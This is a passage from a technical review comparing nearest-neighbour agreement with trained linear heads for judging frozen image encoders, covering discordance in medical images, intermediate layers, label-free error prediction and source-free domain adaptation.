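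Herzog and Wang's experiments are more persuasive. On an easy set of photographs of cats and dogs, CLIP's precision was 99.3 for text queries and 87.1 for image queries. Encoders trained only on images did even worse on image queries, with 81.8 for DINOv2 and 84.3 for DINOv3, which suggests that the gap is not due to a defect in CLIP. Herzog and Wang attribute it to the ambiguity of using a single photograph as a query. A picture of a cat on a sofa is similar to pictures of other cats and of other sofas, and the encoder has no information about which similarity the dataset's labels describe.

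More labelled images reduce the ambiguity. Herzog and Wang averaged the embeddings of a few images per class and labelled test images by the nearest average, without any text. Accuracy in percent over 11 datasets was:

| Labelled images per class | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.4 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 59.6 |
| 4 | 63.8 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 71.8 |
| 16 | 73.5 | 82.5 | 83.0 | 78.2 |

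SigLIP was trained only on image-text pairs, yet it beats DINOv2 with four or more images per class. SigLIP 2, whose training also compares views of the same image, is barely better than SigLIP. The models were trained on different data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the loss, but the results would be hard to explain if all image-to-image comparisons of this kind were seriously flawed.

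Herzog and Wang also improved image search with a simpler method than artificial words. They found the directions along which the text embeddings of ImageNet's class names vary most, kept half of them, and compared images only along that half. Average precision over 13 datasets rose from 53.7 to 61.3 for CLIP ViT-L/14, compared with 57.0 for the artificial words. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 gained about equally, by 5.6 and 5.8 points, which again suggests that the lack of image comparisons in training is not the cause.

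The same projection worsened results by 2.3 points for matching driving scenes by weather and by 1.0 point for matching them by time of day. Class names help to select directions that describe objects, and the discarded directions contained information about the weather. Neighbour label agreement in CLIP can therefore be low because neighbours share a property that the labels do not record. Agreement after the projection may better estimate the object information in the embedding, but it depends on the projection as well as the encoder.

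Herzog and Wang say that the usual evidence doesn't support the hypothesis, but that they haven't strictly disproved it. Neither side tested distribution shift. The best evidence on distribution shift is still the comparison on Chameleon, where nearest neighbours from the source data in CLIP's feature space detected generated images better than a linear head did.

### Language models that read image encoders

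Many current vision-language models pass an image encoder's output to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. The language model then serves as the head, although it has billions of weights and never fits a boundary between classes. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared such models with a direct readout of their own image encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between pictures. The full models did substantially worse than the direct readout, and their accuracy dropped to near chance.

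One task is to pick which of four points in one picture corresponds to a marked point in another. A direct readout can do this by nearest-neighbour search, choosing the candidate whose encoder features are most similar to those at the marked point. The language model often does no better than guessing, even though it has access to features from the same encoder.

Fu and colleagues tested whether visual information is lost as it passes through the full model. They probed the image features at every layer and found accuracy similar to that of the encoder alone, so the information was still present. Adding trained vectors to the prompt helped somewhat but didn't close the gap. The models' multiple-choice answers also resembled those they gave without the image. Fu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual representations.

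The result parallels the experiments with refitted heads, though it involves neither object classes nor a deliberate shift between source and target data. It doesn't hold for every kind of question. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues switched off parts of the attention mechanism in three models built on CLIP. They found that CLIP's features provide semantic information that the language model can read directly, and that the language model can make up for some of the features' weaknesses. Naming what is in a picture is much closer to CLIP's training on captions than matching two points is, which may be why the language model is a good head for naming and a poor one for matching.

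## Where neighbours miss what a trained head finds

Nearest neighbours can also be the weaker test, because a head trained on the same embeddings may classify an image correctly when the image's neighbours carry the wrong label. There is a clear case in the study that introduced the discordance rate D, the share of positive images that are closer to their nearest negatives than to their nearest positives.

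### Discordance in 22 encoders

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured D for 22 frozen encoders on 605,443 images, of which 551,969 are chest radiographs. They matched radiographs by site and view, and compared other medical images only within the same dataset, birds within the same family and aircraft within the same manufacturer. The study is relevant here because it compares neighbours with trained heads on the same embeddings, although the matching means it is not mainly a test of distribution shift.

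On 12 chest findings, the rates for 11 encoders ranged from 0.277 to 0.463 with equal candidate sets and showed no clear trend with the rarity of the finding. With every available candidate, the rates ranged from 0.732 to 0.927 and rose as the finding became rarer. The table gives D with equal sets for all eight tasks. The untrained encoder is a vision transformer with random weights.

| | Untrained encoder | Trained encoders |
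|---|---|---|
| Tumour tiles | 0.117 | 0.027 to 0.090 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.244 | 0.099 to 0.198 |
| Malignant skin lesions | 0.373 | 0.187 to 0.251 |
| Bird species | 0.436 | 0.045 to 0.063 |
| Aircraft variants | 0.441 | 0.035 to 0.127 |
| Chest findings | 0.463 | 0.277 to 0.428 |
| Glaucoma | 0.461 | 0.431 to 0.548 |
| Mammograms | 0.536 | 0.464 to 0.580 |

An encoder with random weights already places 88% of tumour tiles closer to other tumour tiles, probably because colour and texture are enough to group them. A low D is therefore weak evidence of what an encoder has learned unless an untrained encoder does worse.

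Glaucoma is the reverse case. The median rate over ten encoders is 0.500, which is chance. Yet linear heads on the nine trained encoders reached AUROCs of 0.639 to 0.717, so the embeddings contain information about the disease. D also ranks the encoders badly on this task. The untrained encoder has a lower rate than eight of the nine trained ones, but its head has the lowest AUROC, at 0.585.

### How much more the heads find

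On chest radiographs, the heads add much less. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues scored each image by its mean similarity to the nearest positives minus its mean similarity to the nearest negatives. For ten of the 11 encoders, this score's AUROC was 0.010 to 0.034 below that of a linear head. For RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest radiographs, the neighbour score had the higher AUROC, 0.753 against 0.718 for the head. The comparison is approximate, because the neighbour score works within one site and view and can match two images of the same patient, while the heads were evaluated on a mixed sample.

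The heads also tend to fail on the same images as the neighbours. With thresholds set to catch 80% of positives on validation images, they missed 30.1% of the discordant positives in the test data and 16.5% of the other positives. The miss rate was higher for discordant positives with every encoder, by an average of 13.6 percentage points after adjusting for encoder and finding.

Still, the heads detected about 70% of the discordant positives. That figure overstates their performance, because these thresholds also produce many false alarms. For comparison, the heads labelled as positive 44% of the negatives that lie closer to other negatives. A neighbour vote would call both groups negative, so the gap between 70% and 44% suggests that the heads use information that the vote doesn't capture. However, both figures pool many encoders and findings, and differences in the mix could account for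 some of the gap.

Combining heads didn't help much with the hardest images. In a sample of test images, 263 positives were discordant under most of the 11 encoders. A single head missed 42.6% of them on average, and a majority vote of all 11 heads missed 41.8%. Calling an image positive if any head did cut the misses to 4.9% but flagged 88% of the negatives.

Some discordant positives may be mislabelled, in which case the neighbours are right. Mislabelling doesn't seem to explain much for pneumothorax, though. RAD-DINO's rate was 0.184 on all pneumothorax images and 0.167 on the 233 in which experts had marked the finding.

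### Label directions with little variance

A medical finding often changes an embedding very little. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues covered the annotated region of pneumothorax and pneumonia images with the average pixel value and compared the embeddings before and after. The mean cosine similarity was 0.622 for RAD-DINO but 0.991 for the largest DINOv3 model they tested. Not all of this change is due to the finding. Averaged over the ten trained encoders, covering the finding lowered the similarity by 0.090, and covering a box of the same size elsewhere lowered it by 0.062.

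An invented example shows why this can make neighbours fail where a trained head still works. Suppose an embedding has 101 numbers. One of them, u, averages 0.1 for cows and −0.1 for camels, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. The other 100 describe things like lighting and pose, have a standard deviation of 1, and are unrelated to which animal is shown.

The squared distance between two images is the sum of the squared differences across all 101 numbers. The 100 irrelevant numbers contribute 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 28. If the images show different animals, that adds only 0.04. Among 10,000 candidates, half of them cows, the nearest neighbour of a cow is therefore another cow only about 50.2% of the time. But a head that uses only the sign of u identifies the animal correctly with probability Φ(2), or about 98%.

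A linear head can do this because it can multiply u by a large weight (8 for least squares here), whereas nearest-neighbour distance leaves every direction at the scale the encoder gave it.

Rescaling the embedding helps only partly. After dividing every number by its standard deviation, the nearest neighbour of a cow is a cow about 64% of the time. The number that encodes the label now has as much variance as any other, but it is still only one of the 101 numbers that determine the distance.

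This geometry would produce the glaucoma result, but it remains only a plausible explanation because Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues didn't measure how much the embeddings vary along the direction their heads used. To check this directly, one could divide the variance of the head's scores by the squared length of its weight vector and compare the result with the variance in other directions.

### What amplification costs

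A large weight amplifies noise as well as the label. Suppose the shift to the target images adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 101 numbers in the example. The standard deviation of the irrelevant numbers rises only from 1 to 1.005, but the head's accuracy falls from 98% to 81%.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. Let L be the most that a head's output can change per unit of distance between embeddings. For a linear head, L is the length of the weight vector. Suppose the head scores a positive image x at least m above its threshold and a negative image at least m below that threshold.

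1. The two scores differ by at least 2m, so the embeddings must be at least 2m/L apart.
2. For embeddings of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2s), where s is their cosine similarity.
3. Let c⁻(x) be the mean similarity of x to its k nearest negatives. At least one of those negatives has a similarity of c⁻(x) or more, because the largest value is never below the mean.

Any head that separates x from that negative with margin m must therefore satisfy

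m/L ≤ ½ √(2 − 2c⁻(x))

The head's prediction for x can't change unless the embedding moves by at least m/L. This ratio is at most 0.16 when c⁻(x) is 0.95, and at most 0.07 when c⁻(x) is 0.99. Multiplying all the head's weights by ten raises m and L by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

The bound doesn't imply that the head will be wrong, because a head can separate any two different embeddings, however close they are. The bound depends only on c⁻(x), so it applies equally to an image that is even closer to other positives and therefore isn't discordant. Comparing the limits of two encoders can mislead, because some encoders give any two images a high similarity. If a change of camera also moves these encoders' embeddings less, a small safety distance may be enough.

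A trained head can work because the classes lie far apart or because it magnifies a small difference between them. Both kinds of head can have the same accuracy on source data. The distinction matters to a team that expects a shift, because the second kind tolerates less change in the embeddings before it makes errors.

### Earlier layers

Neighbour searches and trained heads usually use the encoder's last layer. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) instead fitted linear heads on every layer of frozen networks already trained on the task. Their datasets included Waterbirds and CelebA, which both contain shortcuts. The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst-classified group.

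| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original head | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| New head on the last layer, source labels | 79.4 | 56.0 |
| New head on the best earlier layer, source labels | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| New head on the last layer, balanced labels | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| New head on the best earlier layer, balanced labels | 93.0 | 89.7 |

A head trained on the last layer with balanced labels does almost as well as one trained on the best earlier layer, so the last layer keeps nearly all the information. But when heads are trained on source labels alone, the last layer falls 26 points behind the earlier one on CelebA. The earlier layer evidently arranges the same information in a way that makes a head less likely to learn the shortcut.

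The source-label result still depends on other labels, because Uselis and Oh used a separate labelled set that represents the shifted data to choose the layer. The best layer varied between datasets, so a team without such a set would have to guess.

They propose an explanation based on distances. For each group, such as blond men, they compared the average distance between training and test images with the average distance among the training images. In the last layer, the rare groups' test images were unusually far from the training images of the same group. The difference was much smaller in earlier layers. The network may have memorised its few rare training images. If so, the encoder's own training images are a poor reference set for a neighbour search in the last layer, because new images of the same kind lie far from them.

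The last layer sometimes loses information. On coloured digits, where colour was a misleading cue, a ResNet's best earlier layer beat its last layer by 16.8 points even when both heads had plenty of target labels. For a vision transformer on the same task, the difference was 1.1 points. With source labels, the best earlier layer's gains were also small, at 0.9 points on the harder photographs of ImageNet-A and 0.3 on the artwork of ImageNet-R. Uselis and Oh chose that layer using the test images, which alone could produce gains of this size.

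These networks had learned the shortcuts during training. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) instead studied a general-purpose encoder. It was a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They fitted heads on the class token at each layer, using labels from 11 other datasets. The last layers did well on photographs of flowers but worse than the middle layers on images with heavy noise. After they fine-tuned the encoder on each dataset, the last layer did best. They conclude that the last layers specialise in the pretraining data.

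A later study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), extends this to 15 vision models and 18 datasets, and also covers representations inside the layers. Each transformer layer ends with a small network that widens each token's vector, usually to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result. The usual embedding comes from the layer's output, after the compression. In 65% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, a head worked best on the widened vector at some layer, while the layer output was best in 6%.

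Always using the widened vector from the last layer improved accuracy in 64% of the combinations. On average, it gave 42% of the gain available from the best location, compared with 32% from searching all the layer outputs. The last layer contains more than one vector, and choosing among them can matter more than choosing the layer. A wider vector also gives the head more weights to fit, which may explain part of the advantage. The widened vector isn't a safe default for every encoder. In the earlier study, the best widened vector did better than the best layer output on images with Gaussian noise (61.9% against 58.2%) but worse on clean CIFAR-10 (85.3% against 92.1%).

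For DINOv3 with 307 million weights, the best location beat the usual one by 7.0 points on quick sketches and by 1.7 points on average. For a supervised transformer of the same size, the average gain was 4.4 points. Odonnat and colleagues picked these locations by test accuracy, which inflates the gains somewhat. Their baseline averages the patch tokens and leaves out the class token, so most DINO users would start from a different embedding.

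The reported rank correlation between a dataset's average error and the gain from the best location is 0.87. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a head that is already 99.7% accurate can hardly improve. A more controlled test fitted heads on clean CIFAR-10 images and applied them to corrupted copies. As the corruption became more severe, the gain rose and the best layer moved earlier in the network. Limited room for improvement can't explain why the best layer moved, so this shift is better evidence that the last layers are less robust.

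### Class token and patches

A whole-image embedding can lose a detail that the same layer still represents locally. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five frozen vision transformers on radiographs with annotated lesions in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*. From the last layer, they took the class token or its equivalent, the average of all patch tokens, and the average of only the patches overlapping the lesion. They compared lesions with random regions of the same size in images without that type of lesion. The table gives the range of AUROCs for linear heads across the five encoders.

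| | Class token | All patches | Patches at the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcifications | 0.658 to 0.811 | 0.698 to 0.809 | 0.900 to 0.975 |
| Nodules | 0.688 to 0.836 | 0.737 to 0.841 | 0.899 to 0.964 |
| Masses | 0.562 to 0.862 | 0.680 to 0.820 | 0.948 to 0.991 |

The average of all the patches scored higher than the class token in 10 of the 15 combinations of encoder and lesion type. Across all 15, the mean gain was only about 0.015, compared with about 0.20 for the patches at the lesion. Most of the loss therefore comes from summarising the whole image, of which a typical calcification covers 0.07%, and not from the class token itself.

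Averaging over patches can hide a lesion. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal patches, and a mean of 4 in a patch with a lesion. Using that patch alone gives an AUROC of 0.998. Averaging over all 1,369 patches in a 37 × 37 grid, treated as independent, lowers the AUROC to 0.53, because one lesion patch raises the average by only 4/1,369, or 0.003, while the average varies between healthy images with a standard deviation of 1/37, or 0.027.

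Giving this feature a large weight doesn't help, because the head amplifies the noise in the average along with the lesion's effect, and the noise is nine times as large. Amplification worked in the cow example because the label direction had little variance but even less noise.

Size only partly explains the results for real lesions. The class token did no better on masses than on calcifications, even though masses cover about 30 times the area, but the test set contained only 31 masses. Size did matter within a single lesion type. At detecting whether an image contained a nodule, RAD-DINO's class token scored 0.611 for the smaller half of nodules and 0.854 for the larger half.

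The high scores for local patches could come partly from the head recognising location, because nodules lie in the lungs and a random negative region may lie outside them. Harder negative regions could lower these scores and narrow the gap between the local patches and the class token, since moving a region within an image changes only the local vector. Muthyala and colleagues argue instead that a different choice of negative regions would leave the gap unchanged.

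The paper also reports results for tiny artificial changes inserted into radiographs, but these are harder to believe. For a blurred square four pixels wide, every class token scored 0.500 and the local patches scored at least 0.994. A convolutional network trained to detect the same blur reached only 0.685. BiomedCLIP, one of the five encoders, shrinks each image to 224 × 224 pixels, which leaves the square less than one pixel wide, yet its local patches still scored 0.998. The paper defines the local average only for altered images. If the average for clean images covered more patches, a head could detect that difference instead of the blur.

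The local scores also depend on a box drawn by a radiologist, which a working system wouldn't have. Muthyala and colleagues describe the scores as an upper bound and note that a system would first have to find the suspicious region. A head that learns which patches to weight is one way to do this.

### When only the last layer failed

If neighbours and a refitted head both fail on the usual embedding, the result applies to that embedding, not to the whole encoder. Likewise, when a refit succeeds on an intermediate layer, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, the result applies only to that layer.

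A trained head can find the label more easily in earlier layers, but eventually its success is no longer evidence about the encoder. The input to the first layer is the image itself, which contains everything the encoder could use, so a sufficiently powerful head trained on it is just a new classifier. The claim that an encoder "still has the information" therefore requires a limit on the head's power and a comparison with an untrained encoder of the same design, which would pass many tests on tumour tiles.

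If an equally simple head fitted with the same labels works well on an earlier layer or on the patches, then only the last layer failed, not the whole representation. The CelebA result fits this description, since moving the head to an earlier layer raised worst-group accuracy from 56% to 82% with the same training labels. The small-lesion result fits less well, because the head that succeeded also needed information about the lesion's location.

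## Predicting errors without labels

A deployed classifier receives images without true labels, so nobody can compute neighbour label agreement for them. Researchers have tried several substitutes:

- how mixed the labels of an image's nearest source images are
- whether those neighbours support the head's prediction
- whether two encoders give the image the same neighbours
- whether the prediction stays the same across altered copies of the image

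Some of these scores rank images by risk of error, so that a person can check the doubtful ones. Others rank models by their expected accuracy on target data. A score can do one well and fail at the other. Suppose a score is 0.9 for every image under model A, which is right 90% of the time, and 0.6 for every image under model B, which is right 60% of the time. It ranks the two models correctly but can't separate either model's right predictions from its wrong ones.

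### Mixed or contradictory neighbours

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested the first two substitutes on medical images. Let p be the share of an image's k nearest training images that are positive for a finding. Their neighbourhood impurity is

r = 1 − |2p − 1|

With k = 5, r is 0.8 if two or three neighbours are positive, 0.4 if one or four are, and 0 if none or all are. For r to detect errors, it should be higher for images that the head misclassifies than for images it classifies correctly. The AUROC here measures how reliably r separates the two groups.

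Heads were trained on radiographs from one collection and tested on several sites, with neighbours drawn from that collection's training images. Over 573 combinations of encoder, finding and test site, impurity had a mean AUROC of 0.522 for predicting errors, barely above chance, compared with 0.868 for the head's own confidence. Confidence was significantly better in 538 combinations and significantly worse in seven.

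Impurity is 0 whenever all the neighbours have the same label, even if that label is wrong for the image. A radiograph with pneumothorax whose five neighbours are all negative gets the lowest possible risk score, although heads miss such images more often than others. The score can also take only three values when k is 5, so many images tie, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5.

The second substitute is the discordance margin computed with the head's prediction in place of the true label. If the head predicts "positive" but the image's nearest negatives resemble it more than its nearest positives do, the neighbours contradict that prediction. This substitute worked better than the first, with an AUROC of 0.652, but confidence reached 0.791 on the same images.

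The comparison may overstate how well confidence predicts errors. The heads' thresholds are set to catch 80% of positives, which causes many false alarms when a finding is rare. For example, if 50 of 1,000 images are positive and a head catches 40 of them but also flags half of the negatives, it makes 485 errors, of which 475 are false alarms. If the head never gives the finding a probability above one half, every flagged image has lower confidence than every unflagged one. Confidence then has an AUROC of about 0.95, even if it is random within the flagged and unflagged groups. Part of the 0.868 may therefore reflect rare findings and low thresholds. Impurity predicts errors at close to chance level regardless of this effect.

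Impurity also did worse than confidence on all seven tasks outside chest radiography. The gap was large for tumour tiles (0.659 against 0.919) and small for diabetic retinopathy (0.639 against 0.657). On bird species, impurity scored 0.419, so heads made more errors where the neighbours agreed. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to these two scores. They compared each score with confidence but didn't combine either with it, so the tests don't show whether using neighbours and confidence together would predict errors better than confidence alone.

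### A second encoder's neighbours

Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *Great Models Think Alike*, did combine them, using a general pretrained encoder such as CLIP to check a classifier with its own encoder:

1. Find the test image's k nearest training images under the classifier's encoder.
2. Rank all the training images by their similarity to the test image under CLIP.
3. Give each of the k images a credit of 1/log(rank + 1), add up the credits, and divide by the total they would have if they filled the first k ranks.

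If the classifier's three nearest images have ranks 1, 3 and 5 under CLIP, the agreement score is 0.89. The score resembles mutual-neighbour overlap, with extra credit for high ranks, and doesn't use the neighbours' labels. Deng and colleagues divide the classifier's class scores by t + t_s × agreement before computing confidence, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class. They fit t and t_s on labelled validation images.

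The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors on shifted data. The second column of each pair uses two pretrained encoders, CLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k.

| | ResNet-50, confidence | ResNet-50, with agreement | Transformer, confidence | Transformer, with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.891 | 0.961 | 0.965 | 0.966 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.778 | 0.928 | 0.924 | 0.935 |
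| CIFAR-100-C | 0.777 | 0.835 | 0.876 | 0.884 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.839 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.848 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.833 |

Agreement greatly improves error prediction for the ResNet-50 on small corrupted images, but hardly at all on the ImageNet datasets. For the transformer, the gain is at most two points on any dataset. Deng and colleagues also compared pretrained encoders on the same dataset and found that those with higher k-NN accuracy were better at detecting the classifier's errors. The simplest explanation is that a stronger encoder helps reveal a weaker one's errors. A team with access to the stronger encoder might do better to train its classification head on that encoder, but Deng and colleagues did not test this.

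The same experiments include TrustScore, an older method that also checks whether neighbours support the head's prediction. It compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. With the ResNet-50, TrustScore did better than confidence on CIFAR-10-C (0.820 to 0.778) but much worse on ImageNetV2 (0.749 to 0.839).

If two encoders both group images by background, they would both place a cow on sand near camels, and their agreement would raise confidence in the wrong label, "camel". Encoders pretrained on the same data tended to produce similar agreement scores even when their architectures differed, so Deng and colleagues recommend combining encoders pretrained on different data.

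### Altered copies and agreement between heads

The evidence for ranking models is stronger. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) define an image's neighbourhood as a set of altered copies of it, not as other images. They made ten copies of each target image and computed the share to which the model gave the most common label. If the model labels seven copies "cat" and three "dog", the image's score is 0.7. The model's score is the average over the target images.

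The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between this score and target accuracy was 0.750 with RandAugment, which applies random combinations of changes such as rotations and colour shifts. If there are no ties, the score ranks about 87% of pairs of models correctly. An earlier confidence-based method reached 0.542, or 77% of pairs. The choice of alterations matters a lot, since flips and crops gave 0.202, or 60%.

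Ng and colleagues also predicted accuracy itself, with an R² of 0.892 for RandAugment and 0.361 for flips and crops. These predictions required labels from the target dataset, because they converted scores into accuracies by fitting a line to other models' measured accuracy on that dataset. The sample of 3,222 models is also less relevant to pretrained encoders than its size suggests. Only 268 of the models classified images, and these were convolutional networks tested on digits and on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets.

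Stable predictions are weak evidence about any single image. Ten altered copies of a photo of a cow on sand still show sand, so a head that relies on the background can label them all "camel" and get a perfect stability score. Averaging over a dataset works only if models with more stable predictions also tend to be more accurate, as they did in these experiments.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) covers linear heads on a frozen CLIP encoder and needs no target labels. The method trains several heads and counts how often each pair makes the same prediction, first on source data and then on target data. On many benchmarks, the accuracies of the heads and the agreement of the pairs follow the same line:

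Φ⁻¹(target value) = a · Φ⁻¹(source value) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability function Φ from the cow example. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so it can be used to find a and b. The line then converts a head's source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a head with 90% source accuracy should have about 78% target accuracy.

The heads must make sufficiently different errors. With different random starting weights, the estimates for CIFAR-10-C were off by 14.6% of the true value on average, or about ten percentage points for a head with 70% accuracy. The error was 37.0% when the heads differed only in the order of the training data, and 35.9% when each saw a different random tenth of the data. Those heads agreed too often on the target images, so the line overestimated their accuracy. Very long training should erase the effect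 of a linear head's starting weights, so the method probably depends on stopping early. On the Camelyon tumour patches, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line. Users can check agreement without labels, so its failure to follow a line can serve as a warning.

### The shape of the source embeddings

Some researchers have tried to predict robustness from source data alone. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, build a separate graph for each class and link two images if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours. They call the method label-free, but it uses source labels to separate the classes. They compute two quantities for each graph:

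- Torsion is the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that records which images are linked and how strongly. It tends to be higher for graphs with many loops. With equal link weights, three images in a chain give ln 2, or 0.69, and three in a triangle give ln 2.25, or 0.81.
- Curvature compares the neighbourhoods of two linked images. It is 1 − W/d, where d is the distance between the images along the graph and W is the average distance needed to move one image's neighbours onto the other's. Overlapping neighbourhoods have a high curvature, and neighbourhoods that point away from each other have a negative one.

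Hazratian and Zia saved checkpoints while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared them on shifted data. Accuracy tended to be higher when torsion was lower (rank correlation −0.88) and curvature was higher (+0.68). Two simpler measures, the average length of the embeddings (−0.91) and their anisotropy (+0.93), correlated more strongly with accuracy. Anisotropy measures how unevenly the embeddings spread over directions. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that graph geometry captures something that norm-based measures miss.

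Another weakness of comparing checkpoints is that accuracy on shifted data usually rises during training, so anything else that changes steadily will correlate with it. On the CIFAR test, the last checkpoint was the best, with 89.75% accuracy. Selecting by torsion picked this checkpoint, but so would always choosing the last one. Selecting by curvature alone gave a checkpoint with 71.25% accuracy, and combining both measures gave one with 86.25%.

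Hazratian and Zia ran a second test on corrupted Tiny-ImageNet images. They state that they used the same checkpoints and computed every measure from CIFAR-10 embeddings, yet selecting by torsion gave epoch 20 instead of epoch 199. A rule that depends only on source data gives the same checkpoint for any target, so either the checkpoints differed or the description is incomplete.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov et al., 2026) compares separately trained networks, which is closer to the choice a team faces. The target data contain new classes, so the paper measures success by the accuracy of a new linear probe on the frozen encoder. Its main predictor is the effective dimension of each source class, roughly the number of directions in which the class spreads, with more weight on the images that matter for separating it from other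 classes. Networks that compressed their source classes into fewer dimensions did worse on new classes. Across five architectures trained on CIFAR-10, effective dimension correlated with probe accuracy on new classes at 0.68 to 0.95, compared with 0.12 to 0.76 for source training accuracy.

Chou and colleagues then took 20 ImageNet architectures, each with an older and a newer set of published weights, and predicted which set would transfer better to nine other datasets. They report that geometry was right in 73.02% of cases and ImageNet accuracy in 37.22%. But the newer weights always have the higher ImageNet accuracy, so always choosing the older ones would have been right about 63% of the time, roughly ten points less than geometry. The two reported percentages may not cover the same comparisons. There are 180 pairs of architecture and dataset, and 37.22% is 67 of them, but no whole number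 out of 180 gives 73.02%.

This result concerns how well an encoder supports a new head. It doesn't predict whether an existing head will remain accurate when the images change but the classes stay the same.

### Training on unlabelled neighbours

Source-free domain adaptation goes further and uses neighbours to change the model. A team has a trained source model and unlabelled target images, but no longer has the source data, for example because they are private patient records. The method assumes that target images close together in the embedding share a class. Tejero-de-Pablos, Togashi and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Nearest Neighbors for Source-Free Domain Adaptation under Class Distribution Shift*, describe the basic procedure:

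1. Embed the target images with the source encoder and record the head's class probabilities for each.
2. Find each image's k nearest target images, counting the image itself.
3. Average their probabilities to get a provisional label, called a pseudolabel.
4. Train the encoder and head to predict the pseudolabels, and repeat with the new embeddings.

If the head gives an image a 40% probability of "cow" but its ten neighbours average 70%, training moves the prediction towards "cow". This corrects isolated errors, but not errors that the head makes on the whole neighbourhood. In the cow example, nearly all the target images around a typical cow on sand are cows, so neighbour label agreement is high. But the source head labels nearly all of them "camel", so their average prediction is also "camel" and training doesn't correct the error.

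*Exploiting the Intrinsic Neighborhood Structure for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (2021) introduced a method called NRC, which gives more weight to reciprocal neighbours, meaning pairs in which each image is among the other's k nearest. Measurements in that paper and its extended version, *Trust your Good Friends* (2023), show that reciprocal neighbours predict the true label more often than other neighbours do. One likely reason is that requiring reciprocity limits the influence of hubs, which are images that appear in many neighbour lists. With k = 10, an image that appears in 300 lists has only ten neighbours of its own, so at most ten of those 300 links are reciprocal. *Key Design Choices in Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) explains that NRC also uses neighbours of neighbours, and that a further term keeps some weight on each image's current prediction in case its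 neighbours are unreliable.

Class imbalance weakens the basic assumption, because a rare class's images share a label with their neighbours less often, even if the encoder separates the classes equally well. The source head may also be biased towards classes that were common in the source data. Without labels, a team can't tell whether many images get the label "bicycle" because bicycles are common in the target data or because the head is biased. If the head is biased, training on its pseudolabels reinforces the bias.

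Tejero-de-Pablos and colleagues measured the effect of changing class frequencies on VisDA-C, where the source images are synthetic renderings of 12 kinds of object and the target images are real. They compared the original dataset with a version in which classes common in the source are rare in the target, and vice versa. For one picture of a train, most of the ten nearest neighbours in the original dataset were also trains, but more came from other classes in the altered version. Accuracy after adaptation was 90.0% on the original dataset and 83.6% on the altered version.

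The remedy uses a second encoder, pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on the source data. It takes the 100 nearest neighbours under each encoder and favours images that appear in both lists. During adaptation, the proportion of neighbours with the right class rose for the source model's encoder and stayed flat for the second one. Neighbours that appeared in both lists had the right class more often than those in either encoder's full list. Accuracy recovered to 86.6%, and to 88.8% with a stronger second encoder, a Swin transformer.

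On DomainNet, a weak second encoder, ResNet-50, lowered average accuracy from 80.1% to 72.7%, while a vision transformer raised it to 83.9%. The length of the lists also affects accuracy. On the imbalanced VisDA-C data, lists of 10 or 500 images gave about 84%, nearly the same as with no second encoder. A team without target labels would have trouble choosing the encoder or the list length.

These accuracies are poor evidence about the original embedding, because adaptation changes the encoder. Tejero-de-Pablos and colleagues also tested a single round of neighbour averaging that used only the source model's neighbours and no training. It scored 4.3 points below the unadapted source model on the imbalanced VisDA-C data, 3.0 points above it on Office-Home and 2.8 above it on DomainNet. These differences are approximate, because the baselines may come from separately trained models. But they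 are far smaller than the gain from full adaptation on VisDA-C, where accuracy rose from 43.6% to 83.6%. Most of that gain probably came from repeated training, which moved images of the same class closer together, rather than from neighbourhoods that were already right.

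## Evaluating a representation apart from its head

Measuring the class information in an embedding requires a rule that predicts the class from it, such as a neighbour vote or a linear head, so the score depends on that rule as well as on the embedding.

Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, in effect puts no limit on the head or on the number of labels it can learn from. By this measure, no encoder's output can score higher than the raw pixels. A useful measure therefore has to specify which heads are allowed and how many labels they can learn from.

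### Information that a family of heads can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the choice of heads explicit. Let V be a family of heads, such as all linear ones, that output a probability for each label. The remaining uncertainty about the label Y, given the embedding Z, is the lowest average loss that any head in the family can reach:

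H_V(Y | Z) = min over h in V of the average of −log₂ h(y | z)

H_V(Y) is the same minimum for heads that ignore the embedding. The predictive V-information is the difference:

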